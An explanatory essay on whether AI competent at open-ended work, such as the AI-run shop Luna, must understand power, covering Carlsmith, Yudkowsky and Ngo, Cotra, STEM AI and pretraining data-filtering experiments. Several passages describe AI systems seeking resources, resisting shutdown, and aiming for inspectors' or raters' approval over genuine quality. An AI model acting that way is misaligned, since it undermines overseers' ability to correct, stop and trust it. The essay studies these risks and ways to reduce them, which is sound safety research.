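# The argument that strategic awareness arrives with competence at open-ended real-world tasks

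## The claim and the terms it uses

In the literature on AI risk, strategic awareness means an AI system's understanding of how gaining or losing power would affect its plans. A well-known argument holds that capable systems with faulty objectives will tend to seek power (money, computing hardware, influence over people, staying switched on) because it helps with almost any objective. This argument applies only to systems that can tell that power would help them. Some writers add that any AI good enough to run a business, a research programme or a political campaign will have strategic awareness, because the work requires it. If they are right, developers cannot build systems that do this work but lack strategic awareness.

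In the spring of 2026, the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs gave a shop to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the shop came with $100,000, a corporate credit card, two human employees and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists hiring, inventory, pricing, customers and vendors among Luna's duties. Luna's only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

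To keep that shop open for a year, a manager would need to know what running out of cash would mean and roughly when it would happen if the rent, $90,000 for twelve months, comes out of the $100,000. It would also need some idea of how employees respond to requests, including late ones. SFist reports that Luna scheduled nobody for the opening day and got one of the new employees to come in at the last minute. The manager would need to know which suppliers would mind losing the shop's orders. It would also need to know about Andon Labs, which formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay, has said that it will step in when needed, and could end the shop's run early.

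Running the shop is an *open-ended task* because nobody can list its steps, the relevant facts or the other participants in advance. In Go, by contrast, the rules fix every legal move and there is exactly one opponent. A *world model* is whatever in a system lets it predict how its environment changes in response to actions, such as how sales change when the shop raises the price of a candle. *Leverage* is how much an actor can change what another actor does through its own choice of actions. If a local candle maker sells half her output to the shop, a threat to drop her order would influence her a good deal, but the same threat would have no effect on a national distributor. An *overseer* is the person or system that evaluates, rewards, corrects or can stop an AI system, here Andon Labs.

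### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith (2021) defines strategic awareness in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. A system has strategic awareness when the models it uses to make plans represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping various forms of power over people and the real-world environment. By power he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Cash and a signed lease are small-scale examples.

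Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether a system can use its models to answer questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as humans can. He adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees. A system might have a good idea of how more money would help it but only a vague idea of who could take the money away.

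The definition also requires that the models feed into the system's plans. Carlsmith defines *agentic planning* as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world that link actions to their outcomes. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one does not meet this condition, since it does not choose its words to bring about what the plan would achieve. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the policy it had written itself. A rule stored in a file is not part of the model a system plans with if the rule never affects the system's decisions.

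Carlsmith's negative examples show that a system can plan without strategic awareness. He classes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an agentic planner because it looks ahead and picks moves for their results, but it lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. He thinks self-driving cars lack it too, though he notes that he had not investigated them. As he understood them in 2021, they combined route planning on a rather impoverished model of the world with short-term predictions about behaviour on the road, and neither was enough to answer his two questions. He doesn't require any particular internal mechanism. A system qualifies if it behaves enough like one that plans using a model that includes power for the same predictions to hold. Behaviour can therefore count as evidence, and nobody has to find a representation of power among the system's parameters.

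Carlsmith uses the condition of strategic awareness only to mark the systems to which reasoning about the usefulness of power applies. His example of a system outside that reasoning is an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns in certain storms. People may get hurt, but the AI does not try to keep control of the grid when engineers come to fix it. So a system without strategic awareness can still do a lot of damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that an error with large consequences need not involve any planning against human opposition.

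Strategic awareness does not amount to power-seeking. In a February 2025 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sets out the conditions that lead a system to seek power. Its world models must be good enough to recognise paths to power. Its search for plans must include such a path, which may not happen even when the system has the knowledge. It must care about outcomes over a long enough period, and the attempt must look better to it than its other options. Strategic awareness concerns only the first condition. Someone can therefore accept that every competent business agent understands power and still think that very few would seek it.

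### Neighbouring terms

Several concepts overlap with Carlsmith's concept of strategic awareness, and people often use evidence about one as evidence about another. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) uses *situational awareness* to mean a system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in deployment. A system could have this awareness without knowing what a loan is for, and a trading program could model a market very well without representing that it is a program. To answer Carlsmith's question about being turned off, a system needs some awareness of itself and some understanding of the world.

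A closer notion, which he cites as related to his own, appears in *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about AI. There the concept covers a system's understanding that it is an AI running on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers with beliefs and goals, and that the complicated world outside is relevant to its own goals. The entry treats this understanding as a threshold, because a system that pursues outcomes and knows that shutdown would end its actions can be expected, by default, to start looking for ways to prevent it.

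*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses *strategic competence* to mean the ability to anticipate how other agents will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when the first attempt fails. A shop manager needs much the same abilities. In these terms, the disputed claim is that strategic competence at open-ended work brings strategic awareness.

### The argument in steps

Carlsmith's reasons for expecting strategically aware systems are the usefulness of such models, the training techniques on hand and the side effects of training. The core of the case, written as a deduction, runs:

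1. Open-ended tasks in the real world turn on resources and on what other actors do.
2. To succeed at such a task, a system must model how its own actions change those resources and those actors' choices, and must plan with that model.
3. A model of how one's actions change resources and other actors' choices is a model of power.
4. So a system competent at open-ended tasks has strategic awareness.

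It is almost obvious that open-ended tasks such as running a shop or an election campaign depend on resources and other actors. This is less obvious for a long programme of work in pure mathematics, where computing time is scarce but hardly anyone opposes the work. The claim that open-ended tasks require a model of these things is more open to doubt. A shop can reorder whatever sold last week without any theory of its customers, and how far a business can get with such habits is an empirical question.

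The main problem is treating such a model as a model of power. On Carlsmith's broad notion of power, this is nearly true by definition, since cash, stock and a supplier's goodwill all help with many objectives. But his test questions are about computing hardware and resisting shutdown, and a manager could know exactly what another $20,000 would do for the shop and have no view on either. The argument therefore equivocates if "power" means shop-sized leverage in the premise and control over one's own overseers in the conclusion. Carlsmith himself warns that his reasoning could mislead in this way, by using a weak version of these concepts at one point and a strong version at another.

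The argument most likely gets from the small sense to the large one through the overseer. The shop depends partly on Andon Labs. If planning the year well means predicting what Andon Labs will do, and that depends on what Luna does, then ordinary business raises a question very like the one about shutdown. The disagreement is about whether the task forces that question into the model, or whether a developer could draw the boundary so that it never comes up. The main replies are that an AI can work from a *task-scoped model*, one deliberately limited to what the task needs; that developers can divide open-ended work among narrow systems; that *myopic training*, which rewards each step by itself and passes back no credit from later results, avoids producing long-range planners; and that restricting a system's tools and permissions restricts what it comes to understand.

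Some versions of the argument skip this difficulty. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that because planning is general and useful, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, should be able to plan, and that it would therefore recognise the value of seeking power. AlphaGo shows that the ability to plan is not enough for this, since it can plan but models only the game of Go. The conclusion depends on the "general" in AGI, that is, on the assumption that the system's model already includes the wider world.

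### Three readings of the claim

The claim that competence brings strategic awareness can mean at least three things: that strategically aware planners are useful, that automating many jobs might require them, or that AI systems might become like them without anyone intending it. These need different kinds of evidence, but people who defend the claim do not always keep to one. *power seeking ai and existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, moves through all three within a few lines.

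The *necessity claim* is that open-ended competence is impossible without strategic awareness. One good exception would refute it, such as a system that ran a real business well for years and whose planning involved nothing that could answer Carlsmith's questions. Successes by aware systems barely support the claim, however many there are, because an unaware system might have succeeded too. Supporting it requires a proof or an explanation of why every alternative fails. Defenders should say beforehand which tasks count as open-ended, since otherwise they could dismiss each exception by deciding that its task did not qualify.

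The *efficiency claim* is the weaker claim that competence without strategic awareness is possible but costs more or works less well. Carlsmith's table analogy illustrates both claims. If people pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the only material or just the cheapest, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would pay as much for fire-resistant ones. "Only" corresponds to the necessity claim and "cheapest" to the efficiency claim. An unaware system that runs a shop adequately does not refute the efficiency claim if it costs more or earns less than an aware one. Testing the claim requires comparing systems with and without a broad model on the same task and measuring the difference. A further question is who would pay that difference. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similar distinction about agency in general. It describes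 whether any sufficiently capable AI must be an agent as a matter of debate, but says it seems likely that people will choose to build increasingly agentic systems because of their economic value.

Carlsmith says in the 2025 essay that people can probably get a large amount of useful cognitive labour from AIs that lack the relevant awareness. This is compatible with both claims, because plenty of useful labour is not open-ended.

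The *byproduct claim*, which concerns training more than tasks, is that strategic awareness appears in capable systems without developers aiming for it and is hard to prevent, whether or not the task requires it. On this view, an agent could in principle run a shop without strategic awareness, but the agents developers actually build would have it anyway, because they are made from general models trained on vast amounts of human writing. To test the claim, researchers would have to train systems for other purposes and check for strategic awareness afterwards, or try to keep it out and see whether the systems stay competent. Failing to keep it out with present methods would be weak evidence that better methods would fail too.

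Strategic awareness is hard to test for. A language model trained on enough text about AI may answer both of Carlsmith's questions fluently, whether or not it uses that understanding when it plans. Research on situational awareness has run into a similar problem. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties relevant to losing control of AI. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" for systems up to mid-2025, in part because the two studies with positive results could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Stricter scoring changes the grade to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". The models studied are also a generation old, by the review's own account. Strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense is not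 among the eight properties, so even a firmer grade would not have settled whether a system uses a model of power when it plans.

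## The case that competence brings strategic awareness

Carlsmith makes the fullest case for the claim in the part of his 2021 report on incentives. He assumes that people will want to automate business strategy, research and persuasion, but not that they will use strategically aware planners to do it, since translating a text or classifying a protein seems to need neither plans nor any understanding of power. He still expects people to build them because they would be useful and because current training techniques may make them the easiest systems to build. He adds that sophisticated systems may become such planners without anyone wanting them to.

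### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness. Someone launching a product or running a political campaign faces a complicated, partly new situation with few chances for trial and error. A system that can work out which actions lead to which results, and choose accordingly, has a clear advantage there over one that repeats what worked last time. The same is true of the smaller tasks involved, such as gathering information, talking to stakeholders and dividing up a budget.

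These situations also involve other people. Carlsmith ties strategic awareness to a basic capacity to "understand what is going on", deal with other agents and recognise the available routes to a goal. A shop manager, for example, may need to see that paying a small supplier early could secure the Christmas stock. He thinks clients in business, the military and politics will want plans that find and use "available levers of real-world power", and so will want systems whose models contain those levers. A campaign manager who didn't know what an endorsement or a donor list does for a candidate would be little help. Carlsmith thinks AI would be much less useful if such jobs were left unautomated.

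He extends the argument about planning to systems that only advise or predict, because a good forecaster has to choose what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. This is weaker support for the claim that these systems would have strategic awareness, since a program that forecasts wheat prices could plan its reading carefully without modeling its own position in the world.

On techniques, Carlsmith argues that the most efficient way to automate many jobs, especially those with little training data, may be to build one system that learns new jobs quickly. Developers might do this by training systems to plan using a broad picture of how the world works, then tuning them for particular tasks. They teach language models about the world with enormous quantities of internet text, and he thinks this method is ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation.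 The text that teaches a model about bankruptcy and dismissal, which it would need to manage a shop, is mixed with a great deal of other text about who controls whom.

His remaining reason is that planning and strategic awareness could arise as byproducts. Training a system hard on something that doesn't look like planning, such as predicting text, could produce a system that plans using a broad model of the world, and the designers might be unable to tell. A system might also work out a strategically important fact from a source that looked harmless. For example, an AI shop manager given only invoices and bank statements could still infer who covers the losses, and therefore who could close the shop. Several narrow systems working together could also behave like an agent even if nobody designed them to.

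Carlsmith notes that planning and broad world models are more likely to emerge as byproducts of training the more useful they are, because training tends to produce what helps. His argument from byproducts therefore depends partly on his argument from usefulness. He writes that he would find it substantially comforting if strategically aware planners were not uniquely useful for the tasks people care about.

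### Awareness as something a general learner picks up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, reaches a similar conclusion without starting from any particular job. Carlsmith credits him with the idea of big-picture strategic awareness, which is closely related to Carlsmith's own concept. The Arbital entry on the idea lists three ways an AI could acquire this awareness. Programmers could teach it the relevant facts, it could be general enough to learn them without their help, or it could be good enough at improving itself to become that general.

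A companion entry, Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, includes among the relevant facts that the internet connects to more computing hardware. It explains generality by contrast with animals. Bees make hives and beavers make dams, but a beaver cannot study a hive and then plan a stronger dam built like a honeycomb. An AI that can learn new domains and connect them could learn that it has an off switch much as it learns anything else. It might also have a rough understanding that its programmers have power over it and can change its objectives, well before it knew enough about computer security to do anything about it.

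This shows that a general learner *could* find these facts. Whether a particular one will find them and use them to plan depends on what it sees and what its training rewards. A shop manager would see plenty of evidence, including messages from the owners, a budget set by someone else, and instructions that others can revise. But most of the shop's daily decisions would be the same whether or not the manager put that evidence together.

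### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued over a closely related question in a long written conversation. Ngo thought it plausible that developers would build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic, meaning they have less motivation and ability to pursue large goals over long periods. Yudkowsky thought that people who expect this underestimate how much understanding and agency have in common.

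In Yudkowsky's analogy, a system that learns to drive red cars very well has also learned nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. Its developers might train it to refuse blue cars, but leaving blue cars out of the training won't keep it from gaining the ability. Yudkowsky was talking about hard scientific problems and taking over the world. In the shop example, the red car would be predicting suppliers and the blue car would be predicting one's overseers. This would help with the weakest step in the argument, from leverage on the scale of a shop to control over whoever can shut the system down. But Yudkowsky also says that a system with this latent ability may never have driven a blue car. In Carlsmith's terms, being one small step away from a model of one's overseers is different from planning with such a model.

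Yudkowsky agreed that a superhuman theorem prover might well not be agentic, and that a fairly shallow system might even prove a famous conjecture by combining a huge memory with a huge search. He thought science was harder to separate from agency, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to design experiments, which is a kind of planning. Ngo answered that a file of particle collider results is very different from what one sees and hears while steering a body. He could imagine an AI that solves scientific problems while hardly knowing that it is an AI or that anyone is training it.

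Yudkowsky then separated the question of whether science inseparably requires a system to model itself from the question of whether developers will have built something so close to modelling itself that it ends up doing so, especially if that helps even slightly. He was worried about the second. Ngo replied that self-modelling would be "a very hard thing for an AI to stumble across by accident" unless training pushed strongly towards it. When Ngo later summarised Yudkowsky as saying that an AI able to solve hard problems "will need to" search in a very general way, Yudkowsky objected: "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He said that one could in principle build a driver of red cars that was totally incapable of driving blue ones, but he didn't expect gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network during training, to find that driver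 first.

Ngo suggested making the dispute more concrete by asking how much extra reward an AI that designs microscopic machines would get in training from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. The gain may be very small for that AI, but it is surely large for one that manages a shop, because customers and staff are most of the job. Yudkowsky replied that human abilities did not arise that way. Our ancestors gained nothing from understanding nuclear power, but on his account, selection for making tools and outwitting rivals produced minds that could model other people, then themselves, and eventually reactors. That is a speculative reconstruction of a single case, and Ngo had already given a reason why it might not apply to neural networks. Human genes pass on little knowledge, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours very general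 learners, whereas a neural network keeps what it learned in training. Yudkowsky agreed that this difference was real.

Ngo also thought that an agent would still lack a skill if training never rewarded it. His example was an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which would lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky pointed to a language model that, as he remembered, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising, and he thought a hundredfold one would probably come eventually.

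The two were closer on running a company, which is the kind of task at issue here. Ngo said that being a chief executive requires coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). He also said that good science requires much less causal impact on the world than being a chief executive does. He did not say that a chief executive needs a model of power. But the systems he offered as grounds for optimism were theorem provers, analysts of other people's data and agents that break down after a week, and none of them could run a company.

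Neither had a way to settle the matter. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what mathematics requires will think the abilities it involves are more separable than they are. Ngo said that ignorance often leads to the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how abilities work lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that anything able to see could also hear. He also admitted that he had not found a way to convey the deeper theory behind his confidence, so readers have only the analogy and the story about evolution. Ngo complained that Yudkowsky trusted one very abstract idea too much, and they began their next conversation with that point.

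The systems that followed did not fully match either man's expectations. Ngo had counted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence for his side because it could do some reasoning and was hardly agentic. Yudkowsky saw it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns and doubted that making such models bigger would be enough for AGI. Developers have since turned language models into agents like Luna, though with a good deal of training beyond text prediction.

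### Cotra's argument from diverse training

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave an early statement of the argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), when GPT-3 was still a natural example of a current model. She connects awareness to one way of training AI. In her example, a company called Magma wants a model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a desk with a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do on computers. After that, Magma rewards it for good results on a wide range of tasks, such as maths puzzles, games, programming and business advice, with humans judging much of the work.

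Her argument begins with the effect of variety. A model that only has to predict one newspaper's wedding announcements could memorise them, but one that has to predict many kinds of text very accurately cannot memorise them all or rely on crude statistics. This pushes it to learn deeper regularities, including something like intuitive psychology. Training on many difficult tasks adds to this pressure.

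Cotra then argues that Alex could learn from human ratings what the raters notice, want and misjudge. Magma wants Alex to automate machine learning research, so Alex has to understand how people design, train and reward systems much like itself. Alex can also read whatever people have written about models of its kind. Cotra concludes that being a machine learning model would be about as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall. She compares Alex to a law firm associate who knows exactly how drinking with colleagues after work affects the chance of making partner.

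Cotra calls this understanding situational awareness. She defines the term broadly, to include an AI's grasp of its position relative to actors who may have power over it and of how its actions can affect them. This is close to strategic awareness, so her argument is relevant to Carlsmith's claim despite the different term.

Cotra thinks that if Magma tried to hide the clues, less obvious ones would remain, and that removing everything Alex could use to reach the conclusion "would dramatically curtail its economic value". This is very plausible for Alex, whose work includes research on machine learning and computer chips, and so includes predicting what would happen if a model like itself had more computing power. It is much less obvious for a shop manager, who could keep track of when the rent is due without knowing anything about AI training.

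Cotra's scenario has a limited scope. She assumes that the training works and that Alex becomes a generally competent, creative planner, so her argument starts from general competence, not competence at any one open-ended task. She also says that her main expectation was a different scenario, with more specialisation and division of labour among models.

One item on her list suggests that some of this awareness would be taught deliberately. She expects the people who rate Alex to teach it that it is a machine learning model, because knowing this makes it a better assistant. In Arbital's terms this is awareness by instruction, and a developer who regretted it could stop teaching it. The reading material and the research work would be much harder to give up.

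### Carlsmith's doubts, and how his examples have aged

Carlsmith warns against trusting the case he has just made. We know that humans plan with a big picture in mind, but the pressures that shape AI systems may be very different from those that shaped human evolution. He says that inferring an AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task has a "quite poor" record. For example, someone who reasoned this way about squirrels might credit them with a plan for the winter.

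His examples from AI were code, StarCraft and driving. It was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 planned when they wrote complex code, or whether DeepMind's program AlphaStar planned when it played StarCraft, a strategy video game in which players gather resources and build armies, though one might have expected both tasks to take high-level planning. The self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to need it.

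Coding has changed the most. General language models now work for hours on software projects, breaking a job into steps, running tests and revising earlier decisions when something fails. Some of this could be a long chain of short reactions linked by a file of notes. But Carlsmith asks only that a system behave enough like a planner for the same predictions to hold, and these systems often do. The view that serious programming needs planning therefore looks stronger now than it did in 2021, at least for long jobs.

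But planning is only half of what the claim needs. The other half is an understanding of power, which programming does not require, because a codebase has no interests and does not control anyone's funding. The models that write code can also talk fluently about power, but they learned that mostly from text. If this supports Carlsmith's view, it does so through his argument from techniques. In 2021 the idea that general training would spread strategic knowledge was a forecast. By 2026 developers were starting with models that already had this knowledge and then giving them work, which makes usefulness less important to the case than Carlsmith thought.

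Long coding runs are little evidence about AlphaStar, which was trained on a single game. Cotra suggests that AlphaStar and OpenAI's Dota-playing program arguably memorised large numbers of move sequences, having played far more games than any human could. If she is right, strong play against opponents is weak evidence of planning. Even if AlphaStar did plan, the resources and enemies in its plans existed only inside the game, so it would have been no more strategically aware than AlphaGo.

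Driving is still the best example in support of Carlsmith's caution. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, among pedestrians and other drivers whose behaviour they have to predict, and nothing suggests that this requires a model of who could shut the service down. But the taxi only drives, while people at the company handle the open-ended part of the business: which cities to enter, how to deal with regulators and what to do after a crash. The example shows that a system can handle other agents competently for a few seconds at a time without strategic awareness, which is much less than running the company.

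### Which step each author supports

In the four-step version of the argument, Carlsmith's point about usefulness supports the first two steps, that open-ended tasks depend on resources and other actors and that success at them takes planning with a model of both. His support for the second is hedged, since he says that many tasks "seem to require or substantially benefit from" these abilities. His remark about levers of real-world power supports the third step for business, military and political levers, but not for the off switch. He mainly defends the efficiency claim, with the byproduct claim as a weaker addition. He does not go as far as the necessity claim, because he distrusts inferring the abilities an AI will need for a task from those humans use. He suggests that several narrower systems might together do a chief executive's planning, but this is not an exception to the claim, since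 he counts the combination as strategically aware.

Yudkowsky's analogy of the cars supports the third step by giving a reason why a model of some actors would extend easily to the actors in charge. He doesn't otherwise rely on the steps, because his general learner becomes strategically aware whatever its job is. He defends the byproduct claim and explicitly rejects the necessity claim. Cotra also defends the byproduct claim, for models trained on a wide mix of tasks. She defends the efficiency claim as well when she discusses the drawbacks of censoring what a model can learn, and this defense is most convincing for AI that does AI research.

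Ngo comes closest to the second step when he lists what a chief executive needs, but his list doesn't include a model of power. He disputes the byproduct claim because he expects abilities that training doesn't reward to stay absent or weak. None of the four defends the necessity claim.

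## The case for giving an AI only the knowledge its task needs

When Ngo described an AI that solves scientific problems while hardly knowing that it is an AI in 2021, other researchers had already suggested building such systems on purpose. They start from the observation that a person can know one subject well and another badly, like a fine chemist who is hopeless with money. If AI systems can be lopsided in the same way, developers could build one that is expert in chemistry but has only a faint idea of people, institutions or its own existence. It could not answer Carlsmith's questions about computing power and shutdown, so its plans could not depend on the answers.

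AlphaFold, developed by DeepMind, is a system of this kind. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories used to spend months or years working out each structure. AlphaFold learned from sequences and structures that biologists had already collected, and nothing in that material concerns funding agencies or data centres. It also doesn't plan, so it is even further from strategic awareness than AlphaGo. It shows that software can solve a hard and valuable scientific problem without any understanding of power. But the problem's input and output always have the same form, so AlphaFold is not an exception to a claim about open-ended work.

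### Science without people

A 2020 proposal called STEM AI would extend this approach to a much more general system. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools (methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network) to check that the model wasn't reasoning about anything outside those problems. Such a system might be extremely capable and still bad at deceiving people, because it would have no model of them.

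Under the proposal, the best possible solver of STEM problems would probably still have uses for resources and influence that put it at odds with humans. It would be safe because it never considers the world in which it could get them. This protection could fail if a model confined to its own problems built a second, unconfined model as a step towards solving one of them.

Kumar and Garrabrant made a more detailed case for keeping knowledge of people out of an AI in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean a learned stand-in for human judgement, such as a program that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. Their main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and the designs look good to inspectors. If the AI has no human model, this is fairly strong evidence that the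 designs are good, because the AI had no way of aiming at what inspectors like. If it has one, it may have aimed for the inspectors' approval instead of a system that works well for passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug in a system that knows a lot about people could do more harm than the same bug in a system that knows only about puzzles. They think a system with an accurate model of humans is only a small step away from one that manipulates them. Yudkowsky's analogy of the red and blue cars rests on much the same thought, but Kumar and Garrabrant concluded from it that developers should look for useful work that needs no model of people.

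Proponents of this approach admit that tasks requiring no knowledge of people are hard to find. Even the problem statement for a transit system has to include something about when people travel and how far they will walk. Puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. People also leave things out when they write down what they want, and a system needs some model of them to guess what they meant. If people check an AI's reasoning and correct it, the corrections teach the AI about them, so a developer who wants no human model may have to give up close supervision too. That could be a bad trade, since supervision might prevent more harm than the AI's ignorance of people does.

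Within these limits, the approach covers a lot of valuable work. Knowledge of the subject alone can take an AI far in designing molecules, alloys and computer chips, proving theorems and predicting how proteins fold. The STEM AI proposal suggests that protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything else advanced AI might produce. The approach excludes work that is mostly about dealing with people, such as sales, hiring, negotiation, law and politics. It also excludes most help with making later AI systems safe, because that requires thinking about both humans and AIs.

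In a research programme, a system with no model of people might do most of the calculations and propose most of the experiments, but it could not judge whether a grant committee would pay for them or whether a key collaborator was about to leave. The approach is therefore a good answer to the claim that all highly capable AI must be strategically aware, but a much weaker answer to the necessity claim, which is about running the whole programme.

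### Removing text before training

STEM AI would need a model that had never been trained on ordinary text. Developers now build most general systems on language models trained on a very large part of the internet, so in practice they would have to filter the training data or remove knowledge from the trained model. Removing knowledge after training has worked badly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred further training steps consistently undid the existing methods. Three groups have therefore tried to keep the knowledge out from the start.

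O'Brien and colleagues chose knowledge related to biological weapons. They avoided testing anything dangerous by using a public set of multiple-choice questions on neighbouring topics such as virology and genetic engineering. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on those topics, and their stricter filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They replaced these with other text and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

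The filtered models did much worse on the biothreat questions than a model trained on everything, and scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. Their scores on unrelated tests did not drop noticeably. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. However, the unfiltered model was not an expert, since the researchers had trained it only until it passed 50% on a test where guessing gives 25%. They also found that always picking the longest answer gave 46%, so they built harder versions of the test for the main comparisons.

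Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. They used a small classifier to mark individual tokens as medical, so they could filter out one sentence about an infection and keep the rest of a news article. In one version, the model could still read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them. Replacing the marked tokens with a placeholder was more effective.

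Researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data with medical content filtered out, then estimated how much computing an ordinary model needs to predict medical text equally badly. To match the largest filtered model, an ordinary model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, it needed about one-thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is encouraging for a method meant for much larger systems. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in other subjects.

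These models could still tell medical text from other text, though they understood little of it. Rathi and Radford found that a model with medical tokens removed from its training data was easier to train to refuse medical questions than an ordinary model, and it refused about twice as often. They suspect this is because the model only has to separate what it has seen from what it hasn't.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, once every fifty steps of ordinary training, they took a step in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting the most medical documents of all. They measured resistance to relearning by counting how much text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, the model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At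 about a billion parameters, this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. For their smallest model, the factor was 3. The side effects were mostly in biology, where the largest model did somewhat worse than one with filtering alone.

The amount is still fairly small even when multiplied by twenty. The billion-parameter model had trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, and it caught up after reading about 0.01 per cent as many again. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens, but that experiment used a different measure. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on picking up its style and vocabulary, whereas answering the biothreat questions requires particular facts. Filtering therefore does not make a model slow to learn a subject in general. A company that kept training its model on its own records could quickly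 restore a removed subject if the records were full of it.

### Whether the method works for power

Medicine is close to an ideal subject for this kind of filtering. It has its own journals and a large vocabulary that rarely appears elsewhere, so a word like "catheter" identifies a text as medical. An ambiguous word like "virus" could refer to medicine or computer security, but the surrounding words usually show which is meant.

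Few words are specific to the subject of power. A sentence in a novel such as "She waited until the mill had no other buyer, and then offered half" contains no term that a blocklist would catch, but it teaches how leverage works about as clearly as a textbook does. The same lesson appears in histories, court reports, sports news, letters to landlords and children's stories. A filter that caught most of it would have to remove a large part of all writing about people, and with it much of what makes a language model useful for ordinary work. Rathi and Radford found that stricter filters, which removed up to half of all tokens, kept out more medical knowledge but also lowered performance on everything else. Nobody has measured how much text a filter for power would have to remove, but it would probably be far more than the 8% that *Deep Ignorance* removed.

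Small amounts of text that filtering misses can also matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a model OpenAI trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the traces of it in those documents. They also found that slightly less accurate labels made filtering much less effective, although larger models and a stricter threshold could partly make up for this. If the filter targeted knowledge about power, traces would remain throughout the data, and an accurate label would be hard even to define.

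O'Brien and colleagues note that other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to misuse. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies that don't depend on particular facts, such as rudeness or compliance. An understanding of leverage is not strictly a tendency of this kind, but it is also neither precise nor confined to a few documents.

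Facts about an AI's own situation are much better suited to filtering, because relatively few documents contain them and those documents use distinctive words. These facts include which company trains the model, what a data centre does, and that researchers sometimes test models by tempting them to misbehave. Rathi and Radford say their results "likely extend" to filtering text about such tests and about the monitoring of models, though they did not try it. If they are right, a developer might be able to remove much of what an AI would need to answer Carlsmith's questions about itself, while leaving it able to understand a supplier or a rival.

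A brief search found no experiment that removed strategic or situational knowledge from a model's training text and then tested whether the model still had it. In the closest one, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues removed most discussion of AI but kept basic knowledge of what AI is. Their blocklist flagged 9.30% of the main training data, including stories about hostile machines. They then gave the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter model thousands of short scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions, one of which was a misbehaving option that would help with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The filtered model chose that option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on all the data. On a second set of questions, the figures were 22% and 40%.

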